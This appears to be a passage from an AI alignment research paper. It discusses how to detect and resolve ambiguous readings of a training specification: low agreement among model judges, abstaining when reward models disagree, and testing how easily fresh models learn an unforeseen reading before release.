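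The three judges, all language models, had a kappa of 0.42 across 5,000 answers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues think people would also find many of these cases a matter of interpretation. If so, asking more people would measure how opinion is split but wouldn't identify a correct reading.

Finding the dispute early is still useful because the developer can decide how the system should behave, state the decision in the spec and let others criticize it. Otherwise the seed or the pretraining data may determine the behavior without anybody noticing. Reddy and colleagues add that people can check whether the disputed cases are ambiguous or just difficult for the reward models. If people find a case easy, they only need to label it.

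The system could also abstain when its reward models disagree, and leave the decision to a person. As in KWIK learning, nobody has to choose a reading in advance. But the system may have to abstain more often as the number of readings grows. If ten alternative readings each conflict with the main one in 1% of situations, the system could have to abstain in up to 10% of situations. Many of those alternatives might be readings nobody would take seriously.

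Abstaining is also not always neutral. In the trolley case, a system that does nothing leaves the train on its current track, which is the correct choice under one of the two disputed values. Waiting for a person works for most office tasks, but not for decisions that must be made within seconds.

### The value of one unforeseen reading

The procedure can be worth running even if it misses some ambiguities. Once a developer knows about one unexpected reading, such as the reward models' preference for lists, the rarity of situations that reveal it is less of an obstacle, because the developer can generate thousands of cases that separate it from the intended reading.

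An unforeseen reading also shows that the training examples are less complete than the developer thought, which is a good reason to look for other readings. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the examples are complete, since it may have failed at any of the five steps.

Some of the readings it finds will be irrelevant, because a disagreement penalty can produce a rule that fits every example but that ordinary training would almost never learn. A developer could waste a lot of labels ruling it out. To check for this, the developer could adapt Benoit and colleagues' test of how easily networks learn a rule. If fresh models learn the unforeseen reading easily, it deserves attention before release.
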